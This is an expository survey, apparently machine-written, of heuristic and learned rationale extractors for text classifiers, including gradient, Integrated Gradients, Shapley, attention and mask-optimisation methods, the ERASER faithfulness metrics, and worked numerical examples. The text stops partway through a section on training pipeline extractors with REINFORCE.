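# Heuristic and learned rationale extractors for text models

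## What a rationale extractor is and how it is judged

A rationale extractor is a procedure that marks certain words in a text as the reason for a machine-learning model's prediction about that text. The model might sort film reviews into positive and negative, check a claim against an encyclopedia article, or predict whether a court will find a human rights violation. If the model classifies a review as positive, the extractor might mark the words "acting is superb" as the rationale. A rationale always consists of words from the input, so an explanation that a system composes in its own words is not a rationale in this sense.

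Most of the classifiers in this literature descend from BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018, which turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out that the numbers for one word may therefore carry information from any other word in the text, so nobody can trace a prediction back to particular words just by looking inside the model. They add that without a trustworthy account of which words mattered, nobody can tell whether a model is relying on something it should ignore, such as a person's gender.

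### From scores to words

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, set the problem out formally. A task model F (the model whose prediction needs explaining) receives an input x of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the predicted class, ŷ. The rationale extractor E is then a function of all three:

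s = E(F, x, ŷ)

Its output s holds one importance score per token, and the score should express how strongly that token pushed F towards ŷ.

A rationale depends on the model F because two models can predict the same class for the same review based on different words. It also depends on the class, because "thin" in a review may count towards "negative" and against "positive". The class used is the one the model predicts, which may not be the correct one. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) changes an existing method to use the model's prediction instead of the correct label, because a system in use has no access to correct labels.

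Turning scores into a rationale requires choosing which words to keep, a step called binarization. Here is an invented ten-word review with invented scores for the class "positive": The (0.02) script (0.06) is (0.01) thin (0.08) but (0.35) the (0.03) acting (0.30) is (0.10) superb (0.80) throughout (0.12). There are three usual ways to make this choice.

- Top k per cent keeps the highest-scoring share of tokens wherever they stand. With k at 30, the rationale is "but", "acting", "superb".
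- A threshold keeps every token above a fixed score. At 0.5, only "superb" survives.
- The best contiguous span of a given length is the unbroken run with the highest total. For three tokens that is "acting is superb", at 1.20.

Chan and colleagues use top k per cent and describe it as the most common choice. This choice can affect how well people understand a rationale. Jain and colleagues asked crowdworkers to classify film reviews from rationales alone, and their controls included randomly chosen words. People got 84 per cent of the labels right when the random words formed one unbroken stretch, but only 65 per cent when the words were scattered. Their readability ratings were 3.80 and 2.07 out of 5, respectively. Since the words were random in both conditions, the whole gap comes from whether they were contiguous or scattered.

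Researchers also have to choose how long a rationale should be. Jain and colleagues set the length, k, to the average length of the human-marked rationales in each dataset, rounded to the nearest ten per cent. For datasets without human-marked rationales, they used 20 per cent. Namazov and colleagues, working on long court documents, allowed several spans per document and required each to have at least five tokens, since a single word is very unlikely to be a meaningful legal reason.

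### Heuristic or learned

Chan and colleagues classify extractors by whether E is a heuristic function or a learned model. A heuristic extractor is a fixed formula designed by hand, with no parameters trained for extraction. Nearly all are attribution algorithms, which score tokens from the task model's gradients or from how its output changes when the input changes. A learned extractor has its own parameters, which are trained to make its scores or selections meet some objective.

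*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) drew this distinction before the current wording appeared, sorting explanation methods by whether they need training on a dataset before use. That test helps classify LIME, which fits a small linear model to the task model's behaviour around one input. LIME fits a new model for every input, and Chen and colleagues list it as needing no training. MaRC, one of the two methods that Namazov and colleagues examined, is harder to classify because it optimises a mask over the words, but does so anew for each document.

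In the same paper, Chan and colleagues also use "heuristic" in a wider sense, to describe the select-then-predict pipeline, in which an extractor first selects some words and a second model, the predictor, sees only those. They call this design heuristic because it aims for faithfulness through its structure, without optimising for it. That description is fair, but it is better to avoid this sense of the word, because the extractor in such a pipeline may be a trained network, which would make the same system both heuristic and learned.

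### What the predicting model reads

A rationale extractor's scores can be heuristic or learned, and the model that makes the prediction can read the whole text or only the rationale. These choices are separate, and all four combinations exist. People often conflate them, assuming that a learned extractor must be part of a pipeline and that a heuristic one must explain the prediction afterwards.

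| How the scores arise | The predicting model reads the full input | The predicting model reads the rationale alone |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | Integrated Gradients, applied post hoc | FRESH, with the scores cut directly into a rationale |
| Learned | DiffMask | The generator and encoder of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola |

Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. It extracts rationales post hoc, after the task model has finished training. The model reads the full input, and the extraction does not change its behavior.

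DiffMask also explains a model that has finished training and reads the full text, but its scores come from a second, small network. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) trained that network to predict from the task model's internal states which tokens it could mask. They trained it to mask as many tokens as possible while keeping the task model's output close to the original.

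FRESH, the pipeline of Jain and colleagues, starts with a classifier that is trained in the ordinary way but used only for its importance scores, which can come from its gradients, for instance. A cutting rule turns the scores into a rationale, and a separate classifier then trains and predicts on the rationales alone. Jain and colleagues also tried a trained extractor between the two classifiers, so FRESH can fit in either row of the table. Every part of the pipeline of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) is learned. In Jain and colleagues' account, a generator network samples a yes-or-no mask over the tokens, an encoder network predicts from the unmasked ones, and the two train together, with penalties that favour short and unbroken selections.

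Only the right-hand column comes with a guarantee that the predictor had no words of the text beyond those displayed. In FRESH, this guarantee holds even if the scores badly misrepresent the first classifier, because the second classifier reads only the rationale. But the guarantee doesn't cover why a rationale was selected or how the predictor used it, and Jain and colleagues concede that their method does not readily show either.

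The task models in the left-hand column receive the full input, but they need not be fully trained before the extractor is trained. Chan and colleagues train the two together, and the task model still receives every word.

### What makes a rationale good

People want a rationale to be both faithful and plausible, and papers have often blurred the two. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the definitions that later work relies on. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because it gives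 the judge false grounds for trust.

From this they conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. People cannot see which words the model used, which is why they need the explanation, so their approval shows only that the explanation is plausible. The test should not use human-provided correct answers either. An extractor has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a test built on correct answers rewards it for marking what the model should have used.

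They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means that some input will always expose a gap between the two, and a critic can use that input to refute any method. In practice, it matters how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs.

Chan and colleagues add a third requirement, task performance, which concerns how much accuracy the task model loses by being made explainable. Post hoc extraction doesn't reduce accuracy because it doesn't change the model. Any method that alters the model's training, or hides part of the text from it, may reduce accuracy.

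### Measuring faithfulness

The usual metrics come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the correct label. The texts range from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens to medical trial reports averaging 4,761. For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues used two quantities. Write p(ŷ | x) for the task model's probability of the predicted class on the full text, and r for the rationale:

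comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without r)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r alone)

Suppose the task model gives the invented review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the rationale is "acting is superb". Delete those three words and the probability falls to 0.35. Keep only those three words and it stands at 0.82. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. High comprehensiveness is good, because the words mattered. Low sufficiency is good, because little else did. (The name misleads here: a "high sufficiency score" means an insufficient rationale.)

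The class stays fixed throughout, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes explicit when it restates comprehensiveness. At 0.35 the model would now classify the review as negative, but the calculation still uses the probability of "positive". Either quantity can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the rationale raised the predicted probability of the original class.

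Sufficiency and comprehensiveness need to be reported together, because a rationale can score well on one and badly on the other. If a review praises the acting twice and the rationale covers only one mention, the rationale may be sufficient even though removing it barely changes the prediction. Chan and colleagues found the reverse when they trained an extractor and task model on film-review sentences, using BigBird, a BERT-like model for long texts. Training for comprehensiveness alone gave 0.350 on comprehensiveness but a poor 0.310 on sufficiency, where lower is better. Training for both gave 0.302 on comprehensiveness and 0.113 on sufficiency.

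Length also distorts the comparison. A rationale that consists of the whole text has a perfect sufficiency of zero but explains nothing, so two extractors are comparable only at equal length. DeYoung and colleagues suggest either fixing the length at the human average for the dataset, or ranking the tokens by score, taking the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and averaging the results. The second method tests the ranking and does not depend on a single cutoff.

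The reported results include random scores as a baseline, and no figure means much without it. On full film reviews, with a BERT-based classifier, random scores gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. On the short sentence pairs, random scores gave a sufficiency of 0.487. Lower sufficiency is better, so LIME's 0.389 on the same data was an improvement, although it looks very poor in isolation.

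These tests are mostly not applied to pipelines. DeYoung and colleagues treated pipelines as faithful by construction and reported only their agreement with human rationales. Chan and colleagues object that this construction guarantees sufficiency but not comprehensiveness, because the predictor used only the selected words but might have done just as well with the discarded ones.

Both metrics are still widely used. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes them as widely adopted, and *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) applies them to passages that language models cite as their own evidence. However, their definitions have changed over time, so a reader who compares figures across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

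Namazov and colleagues reverse sufficiency so that higher is better, then rescale it against an input with all the text masked out. In the running example, the reversed value is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. If the masked-out input left a probability of 0.30, its reversed value would be 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, and the normalized sufficiency would be (0.92 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.87. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) keeps the original direction but subtracts logarithms of probabilities, which would change 0.55 and 0.08 to 0.94 and 0.09. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech, includes a version that fades each token's numerical representation in proportion to its score instead of deleting tokens.

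DeYoung and colleagues themselves called the measurement of faithfulness an open question. One difficulty is that removing the rationale can leave text that no one would write, such as "The script is thin but the throughout" in the example review.

### Measuring agreement with people

The easy way to judge plausibility is to compare the extractor's output with gold rationales, the words that annotators marked as the reason for the correct label. ERASER has one main metric for binarized rationales and one for raw scores.

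Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P (the share of the extractor's words that are gold) and recall R (the share of gold words that the extractor found), or 2PR / (P + R). If annotators marked "acting is superb" and the extractor returned "but", "acting" and "superb", then precision, recall and F1 are all two thirds.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not require a fixed cutoff. To compute it, one lowers a threshold through the ranked scores, records precision and recall at each step, and takes the area under the curve. A ranking with every gold word on top has an AUPRC of 1. The scores given earlier for the ten-word review have an AUPRC of about 0.76 because "but" and "throughout" rank above words that the annotators marked.

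A good score on these metrics does not imply a good score on faithfulness. On ERASER's film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to a network's summary of the text. Attention agreed better with the annotators, with an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. LIME scored better on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention.

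Gold rationales also have limits. Annotators disagree about which words count as evidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, individual annotators reached an average token F1 of only 0.62 against the majority of their group, so an extractor that scores well below 1 may be doing about as well as a person. Many annotators also stopped once they had marked enough evidence to settle the label, which penalises an extractor for finding the rest. DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive markings for part of the data to correct this. Finally, gold rationales support the correct label. When the task model misclassifies a review, a faithful extractor should mark the words that led to the wrong prediction, but token F1 will count those words as errors.

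## Heuristic extractors and the case for them

Most heuristic extractors score each token by how much removing it changes the model's output, or by gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as the token's numerical representation changes. Others use attention weights, which many models already compute, though this use is disputed.

### How each formula scores a token

In the formulas below, f(x) is the task model's output for the predicted class. The embedding xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i at the model's input, and ∇ᵢf is the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) presents most of these formulas side by side.

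The simplest score is the size of the gradient:

sᵢ = ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖

The gradient for one token is a list of numbers, so the formula uses its length (the L2 norm) as the token's score. A high score means a small change to the token's embedding would change the output a lot. The score is never negative, so it cannot separate words that count towards the class from words that count against it. Scoring all the tokens takes one forward pass, which runs the model on the text, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

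Input times gradient uses the same two passes but multiplies the gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

sᵢ = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

This score can be positive or negative. Bastings and Filippova say the plain gradient measures sensitivity, because it concerns the effect of changing the token, while the product measures saliency, because it estimates what the actual token contributed.

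Both scores depend on the gradient at a single point, and a model that is already certain of its answer may have a gradient close to zero there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients (IG) to avoid this problem. They choose a baseline b that stands for the absence of information, and average the gradients along the straight line from b to x:

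sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(b + α(x − b)) dα

A computer approximates the integral by averaging over m points, at α = 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1, which takes m forward and m backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the exact value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. For text they recommend an all-zero baseline, because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings.

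Deletion of one token at a time, also known as occlusion, needs no gradients:

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

A text of n tokens takes n + 1 forward passes, one for the full text and one for each deletion. Deleting a token can mean removing it from the text, setting its embedding to zero or replacing it with a mask token.

Shapley values come from the economics of cost sharing. Start with the baseline, add the tokens one by one in some order, and note how much the output rises as each one enters. A token's Shapley value is its average rise over all n! possible orders:

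sᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of f(tokens up to and including i) − f(tokens before i)

Each order takes n model calls, and even a ten-word review has 3,628,800 orders. Extractors therefore sample orders or use another approximation, such as those in the SHAP package.

Attention weights take a single forward pass. The network computes a relevance value eᵢ for each token and converts these values into weights that add up to 1:

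sᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Attention weights are the same whichever class is being explained. A variant called scaled attention multiplies each weight by its gradient, which makes the score specific to a class but requires a backward pass. BERT computes many sets of attention weights in every layer, so its users must also choose which to use.

### A worked example

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a review is positive from two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first is 1 if the word "superb" is present and 0 if it is absent, and the second is the same for "brilliant". The output is f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), which is 1 if either or both words are present and 0 if neither is.

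At the actual input, x₁ + x₂ is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so slightly changing either word doesn't affect the output. The gradient is 0 for both words, and so is input times gradient. Deleting either word leaves the sum at 1, so the output stays at 1 and the deletion score is 1 − 1 = 0.

IG raises both words together from a baseline of 0. The gradient is 1 until they reach 0.5, where the output hits its cap, and 0 after that, so the average is 0.5 for each word. The Shapley calculation averages over the two orders in which the words can enter. The first word to enter raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each word averages (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

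| Formula | Passes for a text of n tokens | Score of each word in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, m steps | m forward, m backward | 0.5 exactly; 1/3 with m = 3 |
| Deletion of one token | n + 1 forward | 0 |
| Shapley values, exact | n forward for each of n! orders | 0.5 |
| Attention weights | 1 forward | None, as this model has no attention |

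The 1/3 comes from approximation error. With three steps, IG averages the gradients at 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which are 1, 0 and 0, so the score is 1/3. With 21 steps each word scores 10/21, or about 0.476, and with 101 steps about 0.495. A user can detect the error without knowing the exact scores, because exact IG scores add up to the difference in output between the text and the baseline. That difference is 1 here, but the three-step scores add up to only 2/3. Sundararajan and colleagues advise making this check and adding steps if the sum is off. A later section covers how much the step count affects measured faithfulness.

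Both 0 and 0.5 are valid scores. Removing either word alone would not change the output. But the two words together are the whole reason for the prediction, and an extractor that scores both at 0 has failed to find it.

### The case for a fixed formula

A heuristic extractor works on any trained task model and needs neither its own training set nor annotated rationales. It leaves the task model unchanged, so the model's accuracy stays the same. It computes scores directly from the model's outputs and gradients, so no second network can introduce errors into the explanation. Chan and colleagues, who argue for learned extractors, grant that attribution algorithms work out of the box and have faithfulness-related properties by design, which learned extractors lack. But they object that a fixed formula cannot be trained to do better.

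Sundararajan and colleagues had a further reason for relying on axioms, which are conditions fixed in advance that any acceptable method should meet. They found that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between faults in the attribution method, faults in the model, and strange responses to unnatural inputs.

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. A companion condition requires a score of zero for a feature on which the output does not depend.
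- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input must give the same scores, however differently they are built.
- Completeness: the scores must add up to f(x) − f(b).

The plain gradient violates sensitivity. In a one-word version of the example, f = min(1, x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 but the gradient at 2 is 0. Deletion satisfies sensitivity because, when there is only one word to delete, that word's score is the whole difference in output. It violates completeness in the two-word example, where the scores add up to 0 instead of 1. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which send the output back through the network using their own rules, violate implementation invariance. SHAP satisfies it, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

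IG meets all three conditions, and Sundararajan and colleagues argue that it is the natural choice among methods that do. Only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from baseline to input, meet these conditions and also satisfy linearity, which means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores. IG follows a straight line, the only route that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values.

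This uniqueness result is weaker than it sounds, because Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy the same axioms but give different scores. For f = min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, IG assigns the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies several later sets of axioms that also single out IG, but notes that each fixes the class of methods and the path beforehand.

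The formulas have also exposed faults in models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and found that it treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, they noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores. This led them to find a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

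### Why not attention?

Attention weights also need no training, and they take even less computation. Bastings and Filippova argue against using them to show which input tokens mattered most to a prediction, which is the goal of most papers that offer attention as an explanation. The intended reader is usually a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Gradient and deletion methods were designed to identify the tokens that mattered. An attention weight describes only one point in the computation, and by then the numbers stored for "superb" may already include information from "acting" and "but", so a high weight at that position does not show that the word "superb" mattered. Gradients cover the whole computation from the input embeddings to the output.

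Using attention also saves little computation or code, since most of the alternatives Bastings and Filippova discuss add at most a backward pass, and computing a gradient takes one line of code. Researchers have often judged attention by how well it agrees with gradient scores, and Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone who trusts gradients for that comparison would not use them instead.

Most of the experiments that Bastings and Filippova review suggest that attention weights are an unreliable explanation of a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace could often replace a model's attention weights with completely different ones without changing its prediction, and Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on words that the models demonstrably used. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such findings do not rule out attention as an explanation in every case. Most of the debate concerned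 small recurrent classifiers, in which even random attention weights barely reduce accuracy, so these experiments may not carry over to models that depend on attention more heavily. The argument about mixed information applies to those models too, so it is the stronger reason to prefer gradients or deletion. Bastings and Filippova limit their claim to developers who want to know which tokens mattered, and do not recommend any one saliency method.

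### What a complete set of scores leaves open

Completeness sounds like a guarantee of quality, but it can make scores less informative about what would happen if the input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who has a feature's score and wants to know how the model would respond if that feature changed a little. A loan applicant, for instance, may want to know whether a higher credit score would help. The user has to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", from the score alone. For any method that is complete and linear, which includes IG and SHAP, every decision rule obeys

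specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity (the statistical term, not the axiom) is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models considered. A coin toss that ignores the scores achieves equality, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

This happens because a complete score has to account for everything the model does between the baseline and the input, so behaviour far from the input can cancel out behaviour near it. For example, the two-word models f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) and g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 both output 1 when both words are present and 0 when neither is, and both IG and Shapley values give each word 0.5 under either model. But deleting one word leaves f at 1 and halves g. The gradient and the deletion score distinguish the two models,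 since both give each word 0 under f and 0.5 under g.

The theorem rests on definite assumptions:

- The method is complete, and it is linear in a specific sense: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would receive alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline has some weight outside the range of changes in question.
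- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.
- The user knows nothing else about the model that would narrow the possibilities.

The theorem does not cover linear models, since most methods explain them correctly. It also does not cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove to be perfectly reliable for sufficiently small changes, or deletion, which is not complete. The theorem applies only loosely to text. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but a word's presence has only two. Embeddings vary continuously, but few users want to know what a slight shift in an embedding would do.

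A worst-case result may not matter in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average behavior. For a simple family of one-variable models, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the true local direction between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. SHAP and IG performed little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did better on some of the tabular data but were no better than guessing on images.

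They propose defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. By their calculation, about 20,000 model calls are enough to test whether a smooth model responds to a 5 per cent change in any of ten features, with no false alarms and over 90 per cent of real effects detected. Deletion also tests the model on changed inputs, but with fewer calls. The theorem is therefore an objection to using IG or Shapley scores to predict the effect of a change, not to the other heuristic extractors.

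*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a different limit. When features are collinear (they carry overlapping information), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which is roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. The paper works through several architectures, including boosted trees and Lasso regression. The result matters most to someone who hopes that a ranking will stay the same after retraining.

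### Tests with planted shortcuts

Theorems cannot settle which formula works best on a given text model, and with ordinary data nobody knows which words the model used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, solved the second problem by adding examples in which special tokens determined the label. They added these to two datasets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the second, the token did so only if another special token was also present, and in the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

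They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on the mixed data. On test sets in which every text contained the shortcut, these models reached at least 99.7 per cent accuracy, while models trained on the original data got 50 per cent. The models trained on the mixed data therefore relied on the planted tokens, and a faithful extractor should rank those tokens at the top. Precision below is the share of the top one or two tokens that were planted, and the ranges cover all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

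| Formula | Precision on BERT | Precision on the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| IG, mask-token or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies of each text | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

On BERT, the gradient norm was the best method by a wide margin, although it violates the sensitivity axiom and other researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. IG, which satisfies the axioms, did much worse. On the LSTM, the order was roughly reversed. So neither satisfying the axioms nor succeeding on a different architecture predicted whether a method would find the reason.

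Small details mattered as much as the choice of formula. Averaging the entries of the gradient instead of taking its norm reduced precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used averaged scores in a contemporary study, found single-token shortcuts only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. For IG on BERT, the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend gave the same precision as input times gradient, and a baseline of mask tokens mostly did better.

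These figures come from one training run per model, in English, with two-way labels and reasons of one or two tokens. They cannot show which formula suits a court judgment or a much larger language model. The procedure transfers more easily, since a developer can plant a shortcut of the kind they suspect, retrain, and choose the formula that detects it.

### Choosing the scorer for each text

If no formula is best everywhere, there may be no need to use the same one for every text. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) chooses one for each text using the task model's output. The method computes scores in six ways, including IG, LIME and attention, and extracts a candidate rationale from each set of scores. It then masks each candidate in turn, measures how much the model's output changes, and keeps the candidate that changes it most. The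 same procedure can choose the rationale's length, up to a fixed maximum, and whether it should be a contiguous span or scattered words. It requires more forward passes, but no training or annotation.

They tested this on four classification datasets with BERT and two related models, using versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency rescaled so that higher is better on both. Choosing all three settings separately for each text gave the best comprehensiveness on every dataset. It reached 0.69 on MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, against 0.47 for the best fixed setting, and 0.41 against 0.28 on news articles.

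Much of that gain is expected, because the procedure selects the rationale whose removal changes the output most, and comprehensiveness measures nearly the same thing. Sufficiency is the more independent check, and the best fixed setting scored higher on it on all four datasets. The gap was small on news articles (0.41 against 0.39) and very large on medical trial abstracts (0.85 against 0.49). Some of the loss comes from shorter rationales, as the procedure often stopped below the maximum length. When Chrysostomou and Aletras chose only the scorer per text and kept the length and type fixed, sufficiency recovered to 0.82 on the medical abstracts and rose to 0.44 on news articles, the best of any setting. That restricted version is the more convincing answer to the objection. Users don't have to choose one scorer for every text, and they lose little sufficiency compared with the best one,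 which they could not have identified beforehand.

### Input mask optimization: a borderline case

Chrysostomou and Aletras pick the best of a few ready-made rationales. MaRC, the method that Namazov and colleagues applied to court documents, searches for a good one directly. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, give every word a mask value λ between 0 and 1 and form two blended inputs, where b is a sequence of blank padding tokens:

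kept text = λx + (1 − λ)b

removed text = (1 − λ)x + λb

They then adjust the mask by gradient descent to minimise

−L(kept text) + L(removed text) + size penalty + smoothness penalty

where L is, for example, the logarithm of the probability of the class. The first term rewards sufficiency and the second rewards comprehensiveness. The size penalty is proportional to the square of the average mask value, so it favours short rationales. For smoothness, each word has a weight that also affects its neighbours, with an influence that fades with distance, and the penalty favours a wide reach. The result tends towards unbroken passages, but the mask can still change sharply between two words if the other terms call for it.

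Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews with a standard BERT classifier. In the table, mean average precision measures how well the ranking of words agrees with gold rationales, and span F1 measures how often a marked passage overlaps enough with one that annotators marked. Lower sufficiency scores are better.

| Method | Mean average precision | Span F1 | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
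|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.469 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Deletion | 0.448 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| IG, better of two versions | 0.381 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| LIME | 0.380 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.439 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

MaRC agreed best with the annotators, and its lead was clearest on whole passages. On faithfulness, Shapley sampling scored much better than MaRC on both measures, deletion scored slightly better on sufficiency, and one version of IG scored slightly better on comprehensiveness. Brinner and Zarrieß note that Shapley sampling adds words step by step and records the change in output, which is close to how the two metrics work. Plain gradients reached a comprehensiveness of only 0.292 at best, even when multiplied by the input. The gradient norm had clearly performed best on BERT in the planted-shortcut tests, so the ranking of heuristics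 also depends on the test.

Dropping the objective's term for the removed text reduced comprehensiveness from 0.518 to 0.304. Dropping the smoothness penalty instead raised it slightly, to 0.535, but reduced span F1 from 0.163 to 0.091. In this experiment, then, selecting readable passages reduced faithfulness very little.

MaRC optimises an objective, as a learned extractor does, but it needs no training set for extraction and does not change the task model, so in practice it shares the main advantages of the heuristic methods. It also shares the drawback of the more compute-intensive ones, since each text takes hundreds of forward and backward passes and the work done on one text does not speed up the next.

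## Learned extractors and the case for them

MaRC runs a new search for every text. A learned extractor learns to select words during training, so marking the words of a new text takes little more than one pass through a network. What it learns depends on the training objective and on whether the gradient of that objective can reach the extractor's parameters. Getting the gradient to the parameters is hard because selecting a word is an all-or-nothing step.

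There are two main kinds of learned extractor. One is trained as part of a select-then-predict pipeline, where the predictor receives only the selected words. The other is trained alongside a task model that receives the full text.

### Training inside a pipeline

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, set the pattern for pipelines. They assumed that nobody had marked any rationales, so the only supervision is the correct answer for the whole text. Their generator reads the full text x and gives each word a probability of selection. A random draw turns these probabilities into a mask z, which has a 1 for every selected word and a 0 for every other word. The predictor, which they call the encoder, sees only the selected words. For a text with the correct answer y, the cost is

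cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared error of the prediction made from the rationale alone, so it rewards sufficiency. The second counts the selected words. The third counts the switches between selected and unselected words, so it favours unbroken phrases. In the invented review from earlier, the phrase "acting is superb" and the scattered words "but", "acting", "superb" both have a length penalty of 3λ₁. The phrase has two switches, which adds 2λ₂, while the scattered words have six, which adds 6λ₂. Without the length penalty, the generator could select the whole text, and the pipeline would become an ordinary classifier.

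Training minimises the average loss over all the masks the generator might draw. Nobody can compute that average exactly, because a text of n words has 2ⁿ possible masks. The beer reviews in Lei and colleagues' experiments average 145 words, and a review of that length has more than 10⁴³ possible masks.

Sampling a few masks avoids the sum, but ordinary backpropagation then can't train the generator. Suppose the generator gives "superb" a selection probability of 0.60 and the draw selects it. If the probability rises to 0.61 and the random number stays the same, the word is still selected, the predictor receives the same words, and the loss doesn't change, so the derivative is zero. At the point where the word enters or leaves the mask, the loss jumps and has no derivative. Backpropagation can still train the predictor on the selected words, but it provides no information about which words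 the generator should select instead.

### Getting a gradient past the selection

Lei and colleagues solved this with REINFORCE, a sampling method from reinforcement learning. It relies on an identity that needs no derivative of the cost with respect to the mask:

gradient of the average cost = average over sampled masks of cost(z) × ∇ log p(z | x)

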